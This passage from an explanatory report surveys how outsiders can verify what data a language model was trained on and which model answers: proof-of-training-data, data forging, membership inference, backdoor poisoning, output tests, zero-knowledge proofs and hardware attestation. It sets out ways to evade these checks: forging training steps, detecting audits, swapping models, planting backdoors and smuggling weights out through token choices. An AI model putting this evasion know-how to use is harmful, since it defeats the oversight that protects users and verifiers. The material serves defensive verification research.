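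A similar count gives an upper estimate of how much of the declared data the developer skipped. By definition, 10% of held-out items fall in the lowest tenth of held-out jumps. Skipped items should behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped 30% of a segment, at least 3% of the segment's items should fall in that range. If the verifier finds only 0.4% of the segment's items there, the developer probably skipped no more than about 4%.

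With a 1% sample of the data, these tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The verifier also reruns suspicious segments and a few random ones, which takes additional computation.

Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. It exposed four kinds of deception:

| Deception | What the developer does | What exposes it |
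|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no lasting memorisation of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Hides that jump behind invented checkpoints, which are weighted averages of the two runs | The invented checkpoints show no fresh memorisation |
| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | Too many items in the lowest tenth |
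| Addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by rerunning the segment |

Gluing is an obvious way to fake a closed list. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, raises the possibility of a developer training on its own scraped data first and the trust's data afterwards.

The protocol is weakest at detecting training data that the developer added without declaring it. The memorisation test doesn't help, because the verifier doesn't know which undeclared texts to test. The verifier can catch the addition only if the extra data changed the weights noticeably, or if it happens to rerun an affected segment. The smallest additions and subtractions in the main experiments were 5% of one segment, which is about 25 million tokens, or roughly 200 novels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that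 the method can't detect small additions, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It could still detect a large hidden collection of virology papers.

The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer can't hash data that does not exist yet. This is a serious gap because commercial language models usually go through reinforcement learning after their initial training.

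### Can two datasets give the same weights?

European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and researchers have looked for ways to make a trained model "unlearn" such data. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued that a company cannot prove from a model's weights that the model has unlearned the data, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

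Suppose a model has a single weight, and each training step moves it by the average of the pushes from the texts used. Two texts with pushes of 2 and 6 move the weight by 4, and so do two other texts with pushes of 3 and 5. A developer who used the first pair can therefore claim to have used the second, and anyone who reruns the step with the second pair will get the same result.

This is called data forging. A developer who forges every step that used the novel produces a transcript that omits the novel but still leads to M's weights. Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches for standard models that reproduced each step to within a small error. They concluded that even a full series of checkpoints can't formally prove that an item was absent from the training data, and that auditors have to examine how the developer carried out the training.

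The simplest forgery is to misstate where the data came from, which requires no search. If two websites carry the same article, training on either copy has exactly the same effect on the weights, so the weights can't show whether the developer took the article from the site that licensed it or the one that didn't.

When the texts differ, forging is much harder than the one-weight example suggests, because a real model has millions or billions of weights and the substitute batch has to match the average push on all of them at once. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving unlearning, distinguishes exact forgery, where the match is perfect, from approximate forgery, which leaves a small error.

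*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which exact forgery of a training step is provably impossible. A verifier can check the conditions efficiently at any checkpoint, and every checkpoint the team sampled met them. To settle a copyright lawsuit with this test, as Baluta proposed in a talk about the work, a court would need the training steps, which only the developer can supply.

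This result protects a verifier who insists on a perfect match. A verifier who must allow for rounding errors could still accept an approximate forgery. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured rounding errors and forgery errors on four small models. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the forged step was usually off by at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, it was still off by about 100 times that rounding error. A verifier who had measured the rounding errors would easily reject these forgeries.

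Replacing one item in a batch is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the forging error for a single item was sometimes no larger than the rounding error. The method worked best on items the model already predicted well, since these hardly affect the weights. This is worrying for the novelist, whose book would be a tiny part of any batch. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, each step used 491,520 tokens, so a 500-token page would be about 0.1% of a batch. However, the largest model Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million weights, so their error sizes may not apply to M.

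Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. In one example, the verifier's own reruns differ by about 10⁻⁸, but an honest developer who trained on a different type of chip could be off by 10⁻⁶. A verifier who sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ will reject the honest developer, but raising it to 10⁻⁶ allows forgers errors a hundred times larger.

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) calculate more generally how rare suitable substitutes are. Under certain assumptions, the volume of data points that would pass with tolerance ε shrinks in proportion to ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of values that describe a data point and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the model's update. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 20, this factor is 10⁻²⁰. Dixit and colleagues infer that forged data will look unnatural and that statistical tests could detect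 it.

That inference is too strong for single items. The forgers in the earlier experiments searched through ordinary items from the same dataset, and some of their single-item swaps came close to passing. A deliberate search can find a suitable substitute even when such substitutes are extremely rare among random points.

Forging is therefore mainly a threat when the verifier cannot replay training exactly and must allow for rounding. Proof-of-training-data makes forging harder, because swapping even one item changes the seed and the order of all the data. Baker and colleagues still list detecting data designed to fool partial reruns as an open problem. The replies to Thudi and colleagues all rely on checkpoints and the batches between them, so none of them helps a verifier who has only the final weights.

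### Guessing from the model's replies

The novelist has no checkpoints and can only send M queries. She can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a particular item was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how the target model's predictions differ between inputs it trained on and other inputs. Many later tests simply check whether the target model has an unusually low loss on the item.

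A low loss on the novel could also mean that the novel is easy to predict. The novelist needs to know the false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag her book for a model that never trained on it. If a test flags 60% of the books a model did train on, a flag is strong evidence if the test flags only 1% of other books, and no evidence if it flags 60% of those too.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that she can't measure this rate for a commercial model. She would have to train copies of M in the same way but without her novel. She doesn't know what else was in the training data, and she couldn't afford to train the copies even if she did.

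Researchers have tried several substitutes for these copies. One is to compare the novel with books published after M's cutoff date, when its developer stopped collecting data. But newer books mention newer events and may differ in style, so M could predict the older novel more easily even if it never trained on it. Comparing books from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem. However, this doesn't help with older books, and the developer may have collected its books long before the official date.

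The novelist could also compare the published text with her unpublished drafts. But a model could favor the published text without having been trained on it, because that text is probably more polished and other people write about it once it is published. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second problem with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites.

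Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often falsely flag items that merely resemble something in the training data. A positive result might mean only that M trained on books like hers, and an accused company could use those errors to discredit the test in court.

### Evidence that an author can plant

Zhang and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. The first is a canary, a random string that the author hides in a text before publishing it. Suppose the novelist picks one of the N = 1,000,000,000 possible nine-digit numbers at random and hides it in the code of her novel's web page. Later she ranks all the possible numbers by how likely M finds them. If M's training had nothing to do with her choice, her number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking:

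P(her number ranks in the top k) ≤ k/N

If her number is among the top 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million. She doesn't need to know anything about M's training, because she drew the number at random herself. She can use fewer queries by ranking her number against a random sample of the others. The method requires that nobody copies the number to other pages, and that she can find out how likely each number is under M.

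The test for copied models by Kuditipudi and colleagues relies on similar randomness, but only a company that kept its training records can use the test.

Watermarking is another way to plant evidence. The author or publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text also favours those words, which a statistical test can detect. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which detection succeeded with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked. One novel is a far smaller share of M's data, so this method suits large publishers better.

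For books already in print, the author has to rely on extraction, which means getting M to reproduce the text. A reproduced passage is strong evidence that M trained on those words if it is long (say, 50 tokens), hard to guess and absent from the prompt. However, the developer may have found the words in a review or on a pirate site.

All three methods can prove inclusion, but a negative result is poor evidence of exclusion. The developer may have removed the canary, M may not have memorised enough of the novel to reproduce it, or a filter may block the output. To prove exclusion, the developer has to open its training records. Even then, a developer that did train on the novel could forge a transcript that leaves it out.

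### Why a nearly complete list may not be enough

A list that covers almost all of M's data would be enough for many purposes, such as checking the compute claim. It may not be enough for safety, because a small amount of text can plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, whereas earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. About 250 documents were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

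If each document had 1,000 tokens, the 250 documents would make up about one part in 24,000 of the smallest dataset and one part in a million of the largest. Souly and colleagues did not test models as large as M, but their results suggest that diluting the poison in a bigger dataset offers little protection.

Suppose M trained on 26 trillion tokens and the developer disclosed 99.999% of them. The missing 0.001% would be 260 million tokens, enough for about 1,000 such sets of documents. Proof-of-training-data would be unlikely to find even one set, since the smallest addition in its main experiments was about 100 times larger. Replaying every step exactly would expose the missing documents, at least for a run whose records the developer has committed to. The training data summaries that some laws require are much too coarse to expose them.

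A closed list can also be true and still include poisoned documents. Outsiders can put them on public websites, and an honest developer may collect them without noticing. If M's 26 trillion tokens came from 26 billion documents, an auditor who read a million of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

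## How can anyone tell which model is answering?

Evidence about M's training or safety is useful to a customer only if M is the model that answers. Suppose an independent laboratory tests M in March and publishes reassuring results. A hospital that starts asking M about drug doses in June wants to know that the replies come from the model the laboratory tested.

The developer could save money by serving something other than what it promised. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the likely substitutions, including a smaller model at busy times, weights compressed to fewer bits, skipped layers, a shortened conversation, less hidden reasoning and a cached answer to a similar question. The replies would still look competent. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a proof system for language models, notes that only contracts deter such substitutions today.

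*AViD Workshop 2026* points out that a test would also help honest developers notice an insider who had tampered with a deployed model. It says that proving which version is running is feasible with current methods. The hospital can compare samples of text, ask someone who holds M's weights to repeat the calculation, or demand a cryptographic proof.

### Comparing samples of text

Suppose the laboratory sent M 25 prompts in March, ten times each, and kept the replies. In June the hospital sends the service the same prompts, again ten times each. M chooses its words partly at random, so the two sets of replies will differ even if nothing has changed. The hospital needs to know whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

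Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of how similar two replies are, such as the share of positions where their characters match.
2. For each prompt, calculate the average similarity between pairs of March replies (a), between pairs of June replies (b), and between March and June replies (c).
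3. Calculate a + b − 2c and average it over the prompts.
4. Shuffle the March and June replies to each prompt, divide them into two new groups and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times and see where the original score ranks.

If the same model wrote both sets, a, b and c should be about equal and the score close to zero. If a is 0.40, b is 0.42 and c is 0.35, the score is 0.12. The shuffled scores show how often chance alone would produce a score that large.

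With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against a range of alterations. If the hospital accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm at that detection rate is about 15 times as likely with an altered model as with the original, and a clean result is about 4 times as likely with the original as with an altered one. Gao and her colleagues also tried the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. For 11 of them, the distribution of replies differed from that of Meta's published weights. An honest change of settings can also alter the replies, so this does not prove that 11 companies were cheating.

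The test gets much weaker if the developer substitutes another model for only some of the requests. Suppose M includes a warning in 50% of its replies to some prompt and the cheaper model includes one in 70%. If the developer sends a share s of requests to the cheaper model, warnings appear in 50% + 20% × s of the replies. A tenfold smaller share makes the difference ten times smaller, and detecting it takes about a hundred times as many queries:

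| Share of requests sent to the cheaper model | Share of replies with a warning | Queries for 95% detection and 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | about 60 |
| 10% | 52% | about 6,800 |
| 1% | 50.2% | about 680,000 |

These figures assume the hospital already knows M's 50% rate exactly. A test that uses the whole text would need fewer queries, but the number would still grow the same way.

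In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues examined how a provcould avoid detection. They found that tests based only on text are weak when the provider compresses the model's weights or randomly mixes two models. Token probabilities allow a stronger test, but many services do not reveal them. A provider can also recognise the audit, because few real customers send the same 25 prompts ten times each, and then use M to answer those prompts.

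Some changes hardly affect ordinary replies. If someone fine-tunes a backdoor into M, for example, samples without the trigger will look the same as before. The hospital's test is therefore an easy way to detect a crude, complete substitution, but a clean result is only weak evidence against a careful one.

### Repeating the calculation

A verifier who holds M's weights can test a single reply directly. A model generates a reply one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole text, so the verifier can run the prompt and reply through M together and calculate how likely M was to choose each token, all at once. Using the actual reply also prevents a small rounding difference from changing everything after it. If M would have chosen a different token 40, the verifier still tests token 41 as a continuation of the text the customer received.

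Random sampling makes a dishonest provider somewhat harder to catch, because many different tokens are plausible at each position. The verifier can rule out most of these tokens if it knows the random numbers the provider used. Suppose M gives "daily" a probability of 60% and "weekly" 40%, and the software chooses "daily" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.6. A random number of 0.31 must then produce "daily". If rounding changes the probability to 59.9%, two honest runs disagree only when the random number falls between 0.599 and 0.6, about once in a thousand tokens. A compressed copy of M that gives "daily" 55% disagrees with M fifty times as often.

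If every token behaved like this one and the verifier rejected any 300-token reply with more than two mismatches, it would wrongly reject about 0.4% of honest replies and accept about 3 in 100,000 from the compressed copy. The provider must not choose the random numbers after seeing the reply, because it could then pick numbers that let a cheaper model's reply pass the check.

Adam Karvonen and colleagues built a method of this kind in *DiFR* (2025). Within 300 tokens, it distinguished almost perfectly between the original model and a version whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Such methods must tolerate some variation in replies even without random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that both commercial services and common serving programs on a user's own hardware give varying replies even when the software always chooses the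 most probable token.

The same comparison can help a developer protect its weights. An intruder inside the data centre could smuggle the weights out a few bits at a time by encoding them in the choice between plausible tokens. Roy Rinberg and colleagues (2025) used recomputation to limit that choice. They estimated that, on a model with 30 billion weights, their detector would slow this theft more than 200-fold, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

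The provider can also supply evidence from inside the calculation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes short fingerprints of a model's intermediate numbers. Unlike hashes, these fingerprints stay similar when the numbers change only slightly, so a verifier can allow for rounding. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the fingerprint of 32 tokens takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262,000 for the numbers themselves. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the reply. The method detected every change of model, prompt or number format tested and raised no false alarms, but the tests did not include an opponent who was free to design new attacks.

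The hospital cannot use any of these methods itself. As Song points out, a customer of a closed model never has the weights, the random numbers or the full text the model received, which usually includes hidden instructions from the developer. The laboratory could run the check if the developer trusted it with the weights, but the hospital would then have to trust the laboratory and let it read questions about patients.

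### A proof without the weights

A zero-knowledge proof would let the hospital do the check without trusting anyone with the weights. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from universities and cryptography companies. Rinberg is one of its authors.

The provider publishes one commitment to the weights and then attaches a proof to each reply, which anyone can check on an ordinary processor.

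The proof covers a chain of several steps:

1. The prover records the intermediate results of the model's calculation and commits to them with hashes.
2. It expresses the rules of the calculation as equations. For a step that is not simple arithmetic, it shows that the input and output appear together in a fixed table.
3. It combines the recorded numbers into polynomials, so that the equations become statements about these polynomials.
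4. The hashes determine the random points at which the prover has to evaluate the polynomials. The prover cannot know these points until it has committed to its numbers.
5. The verifier checks that the values at those points are consistent.

A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the random point is chosen from about 1.8 × 10^19 values (the size of the number system FlashProve uses), a false polynomial has at most about a 5 × 10^−14 chance of passing. More checks can reduce that chance further.

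Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion take part in producing each token. The prover has to do work only for the active weights, and it loads them in sections, so a single H100 chip is enough. Help Net Security and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give the main measurements:

| Item | Measurement |
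|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed, 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving speed, one request | 17 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking the proof | 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, 21 seconds with one |
| Chip time compared with ordinary processing | about 72 times, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

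In the last comparison, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the team measured FlashProve against the time that vLLM, a widely used serving program, takes to process a prompt. Models usually process text faster than they generate it, so the overhead is probably lower relative to the time taken to generate a reply.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its best speed.

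Proving every reply of a popular service would still take a lot of computing power. If Maverick answered 10 million requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply, proving them all would occupy about 1,070 H100s around the clock and produce 188 terabytes of proofs a day. The provider would also need a new commitment every 39 hours or so, because each one supports only a limited number of proofs.

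Infobae reports that the current FlashProve prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens per request and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the protocol's security properties. This check does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its Claude services.

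### Why ordinary replies fail the test

FlashProve proves a calculation on whole numbers, but commercial services calculate with rounded decimals. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system from the company MoonMath.ai, explains that the two are incompatible because a proof needs one correct output for each input, while ordinary inference is nondeterministic and can give different outputs for the same input.

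Whole-number arithmetic can also cause errors in a proof, because the proof systems use numbers that wrap around at a large prime. If the prime were 7, 15 would wrap around to 1, so a prover could claim that 3 × 5 = 1. The designer must therefore show that no honest intermediate result is large enough to wrap. In Sable, which uses a prime of about 2 billion, a single sum of 32,768 products can reach a quarter of that limit.

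Anthropic's team therefore built an integer version of Maverick. They started from a release that a third party had compressed to 4 bits and replaced the more complicated functions with tables. Solberg reports that the integer version's most probable token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

Small differences add up over a whole reply. If the two versions disagree at 6.8% of positions, and we treat the positions as independent, a 100-token reply has about a 0.09% chance (0.932^100) of matching throughout. Anthropic's team compared 192 stored replies from ordinary inference with the integer model's first choices, and Ticong reports that none matched at every position.

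A failed match is therefore no evidence that the provider substituted another model, because honest replies fail too. A provider can avoid the problem by serving the integer version to its customers, though its replies will then be slightly different. It can also adopt a looser rule, such as FlashProve's optional one, which checks every token but does not require each to be the model's first choice. The team found that this rule caused no measurable loss of speed, but looser rules let through more replies from a similar, cheaper model.

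By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows the text in the window. Solberg describes everything before that token as input to the calculation. Such a proof would show that the integer version of M chose the last token of the hospital's reply, but not that it wrote the rest. A provider is unlikely to fake the rest to save money, since the proof costs far more than an honest reply, but an attacker could alter a dose earlier in the text. For the hospital, the rule that covers every token is much more useful, even though it is looser.

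### Alternatives to FlashProve

DeepProve, another zero-knowledge system from 2026, is meant for customers who rent cloud servers to run a model. It covers every token generated in response to a prompt, not only the last one. Its developers claim it was the first efficient system to do so.

Sable covers the whole reply as well. It also proves that the model stopped where it should have, whereas a FlashProve verifier would accept a reply that someone had cut short. For random sampling, Sable derives the random numbers partly from a value that the customer supplies, so the provider cannot choose convenient ones. FlashProve does not check sampling at all. Solberg is comparing his own system with a competitor's, but the two designs clearly make different trade-offs:

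| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model measured | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens checked | One by default | The whole reply |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |

The last row compares FlashProve with vLLM but Sable with its own integer engine, so it doesn't show that Sable is cheaper. At public chip prices, a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens would cost 6.4 cents. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights anyone can download. The integer version of a model also differs from the original, and for one model tested, the two versions ranked the same token first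 at only 86.3% of positions. On standard knowledge and mathematics tests, however, the integer versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals.

Song, an independent researcher, proposes proving the calculation as the ordinary service performs it, including its rounding. The chips would run unmodified software and record the numbers that pass between blocks of the calculation. The provider would then prove a random sample of those blocks, each to within its own tolerance. Because every check starts from the numbers the service recorded, rounding errors do not build up from one block to the next. Tests on about 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic produced no false rejections.

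The drawback is that the default settings allow a lot of cheating. Song sets the threshold for bad computation at 50%, so a provider that skips just under half of the computation has no guaranteed chance of being caught. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. This many samples are needed because a dishonest provider could prepare the same reply repeatedly until the samples happened to miss the bad computation. The strictest defaults allow for 2^64 such attempts. Song has proved complete models only at a much smaller scale than Maverick, and the design is too new for others to have tested it thoroughly.

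*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses tools for private inference to verify which model is answering. Some of these tools split a request among several servers so that none can read it, and others let a server compute on encrypted text. A provider that cannot read a request cannot tell a hidden test from a genuine question, so it cannot use the real model only for the tests. Both kinds of tool add significant overhead to ordinary inference, so the approach makes most sense for customers who already need the privacy.

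### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof connects a reply to a commitment, but the hospital still has to connect that commitment to the laboratory's tests. The laboratory could help without receiving the weights, by demanding a proof with every test reply in March and publishing the commitment alongside its results. The hospital would then check that its own proofs use the same commitment. When the provider prepares a new commitment after 16 million requests, it would have to show that the weights have not changed. The laboratory should test the integer version, since that version makes a different choice from ordinary Maverick at one position in fifteen and results for ordinary Maverick would not fully apply to it.

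Many services add hidden instructions to a customer's prompt. FlashProve's verifier needs the prompt, so the developer would have to reveal these instructions or leave them out. Song's design would keep them secret but bind the developer to them with a commitment. Under either design, the developer could still change M's reply with a filter that the proof doesn't cover, but the hospital would notice that the altered text did not match the proof.

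Valid proofs for some replies do not show that M wrote the others. The hospital could demand proofs for a random sample after the developer has committed to all of its replies. If a cheaper model had written 10% of them, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. This test works only if the developer can prove nearly every honest reply, which FlashProve's strict matching rule prevents for ordinary inference. The hospital's sample would also not cover replies to other customers. To show that M answers everyone, the developer needs either a complete record of requests, which an outsider could check against the data centre's traffic, or signed reports from the chips about the software they run.

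A valid proof is no evidence that M is safe. The equations checked are the same whether the weights are harmless or contain a backdoor, so a backdoored model's replies would have valid proofs, even when the backdoor controls them. If M recommends a fatal dose, a proof that covers the whole reply can show that the recommendation came from the committed model and not from a substitute, but the hospital would still need a pharmacist to notice that the dose is wrong.

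## Can the hardware vouch for what it runs?

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital does not have to trust the machine that answered, but the proof takes a lot of extra chip time. Remote attestation requires the hospital to trust the chip, but it takes far less chip time because the chip only signs a statement about its software and does not prove each calculation.

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Running software in such an environment is called confidential computing. If M ran this way, the developer could rent chips from a cloud company without revealing M's weights to it. With suitable software, neither company's staff could read the hospital's questions about patients.

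### From the factory to the signed report

Systems differ in detail, but attestation for the hospital's request would go roughly like this:

1. At the factory, each chip gets a private key that should never leave it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. In Apple's devices, a security processor called the Secure Enclave generates the key itself, and the factory collects only the public half.
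2. When the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it and combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
3. The hospital's computer sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the operator can't pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a new public key whose private half exists only inside the protected area.
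5. The hospital's computer checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
6. If they match, it encrypts the question with the new public key.

The last step prevents the operator from showing the hospital a valid report from one chip and answering the question on another, because only the protected area that produced the report can decrypt the question.

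The machine updates the measurement each time it loads a program:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next program)

If someone alters the second of five programs, the measurement changes at that point and stays different. A program that loads later can't restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to exactly that value.

If the measurement also covers M's weights file, the report is evidence that M is loaded. But the hospital needs an expected value to compare the measurement with. If the developer supplies that value and publishes nothing else, a match shows only that the same unknown program is still running.

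### What an outsider can check in Apple's cloud

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for Apple's phones and computers to process themselves. Apple's own description, *Private Cloud Compute*, explains how the company provides the expected measurements against which servers are checked. Apple publishes the measurement of every release in an append-only log, and a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose signed measurements match an entry in that log.

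Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if it releases the related software updates before then. A phone may therefore send data to a server running a release that nobody outside Apple has inspected yet. The log entry still commits Apple to that release, so Apple can't substitute a cleaner version when researchers examine it later.

| Claim | What an outsider can do | What remains to be trusted |
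|---|---|---|
| The server runs a logged release | Compare its signed measurement with the log | Apple's chips, keys and certificates |
| Apple has not rewritten the log | Check the log's consistency | That the checker has seen the same log as everyone else |
| The release deletes each request after replying | Run the release on a Mac, modify it and watch what it does | That nobody has overlooked a flaw |
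| The server's hardware is unaltered | Very little | Apple's inspections and its outside observer |

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, most of the software runs on a researcher's Mac exactly as it does on the servers, though with demonstration models. Apple has also released source code for some important parts. SecurityWeek reported that these include the part that checks attestations. For much of the remaining software, researchers have to study machine code.

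Those inspections are necessary because the server has to read a request to answer it. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) points out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete what it has read, so deletion depends on the software. Attestation can't show whether that software does what Apple promises. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) says that conventional attestation certifies only which exact program is running.

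An operator can change software after an ordinary inspection, a weakness that PCC does address. Its servers accept no new code while running and have no remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to log in and issue commands. To add secret logging, an engineer would need a new release, with a new measurement in the public log.

### What the hospital still has to believe

The hospital can rely on a valid report only if it trusts the chip's manufacturer. A dishonest manufacturer could keep copies of the private keys, or certify a key that belongs to an ordinary computer with no protected area. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could also certify such a key. The hospital must also trust the chip's firmware, the built-in code that takes the measurements. Nothing measures the first code to run, and a bug there could let altered software report the approved value.

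A dishonest developer has to find one of these ways around the signature. Suppose it has a 2% chance of succeeding. A valid report is then about 50 times as likely from an honest developer as from a dishonest one. Ten thousand valid reports may be hardly better evidence than one, because a flaw that works on one chip will probably work on every chip of the same type.

Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated current protections, and manufacturers don't claim to stop every such attack. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that includes the main chip companies, generally considers basic physical attacks, such as plugging a device into a spare port, to be within the scope of these protections. It excludes attacks on the chip's manufacture and attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware.

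Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might break into an individual server. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each machine, arms a switch that detects if the machine is opened, and checks the machines again at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. Each request goes to a small group of servers chosen without knowledge of the user, so an attacker who controls one server can't use it to target a particular person.

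These precautions suit a hospital that fears hackers or a rogue technician. They are weaker against the operator itself, which owns the building and can work on a chip for months. A verifier of M's claims has the same problem whenever the developer runs its own data centre.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run on Google's cloud, with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware. It said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

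Adding vendors can reduce one risk and increase another. Suppose each of three vendors independently has a 5% chance of a serious security failure. If an attacker must defeat two particular vendors to forge an attestation, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But if a failure at any of the three could expose data, the chance of at least one failure is about 14%. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* makes the same point about the new arrangement, which adds independent roots of trust but also more firmware, suppliers and attestation systems for users to trust.

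### From one chip to a cluster

A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The chips constantly send each other intermediate results, and anyone who can read or change that traffic can get around the protection inside the chips.

Even if all 25 chips produce valid reports, an undeclared chip on the same network could be working with them. To exclude it, the chips have to check each other's reports and encrypt their traffic with keys that they share only with approved neighbours. Encrypting that much traffic at full speed is difficult.

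In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described existing systems as generally impractical for large-scale training, or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. NVIDIA's newest hardware, Vera Rubin NVL72, is meant to change this. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that NVIDIA's partners would start selling it in the second half of the year. Each rack combines 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, and according to VentureBeat it encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA calls it the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack.

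One rack may be enough to run a very large model, but training one takes more. The 10,000 chips in M's training run would fill about 139 such racks, and the traffic between racks needs protection too. The abstract of an NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, mentions a solution for several machines, but the challenges it lists still include attesting dozens of processors and switches as a single trusted system.

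Innocent failures also become more common as the number of parts grows. Suppose one report in a thousand fails innocently, for example because the verifier's list doesn't yet include a firmware update. If the failures are independent, all 108 processors in a rack pass about 90% of the time. With 10,000 chips, the chance that all pass is less than 1 in 20,000. But if the verifier excuses some failures, a dishonest operator could pass off cheating as one of them, as with hardware errors in training.

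A developer like Anthropic, which uses three types of chip, would need attestation from each type, and each would have its own certificates and approved firmware versions. If one type has no suitable attestation, the developer can't use attestation to prove anything about the requests those chips handle.

By 2026, confidential computing on GPUs was an ordinary commercial product. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's version. Customers can get private processing for a moderately large model, but evidence about a whole training cluster that would satisfy a suspicious government is much further away.

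### Chips built for verification

Confidential computing was designed mainly to keep secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware whose main purpose is to let its owner prove what it has done. They call the mechanism a flexHEG, and it has two parts:

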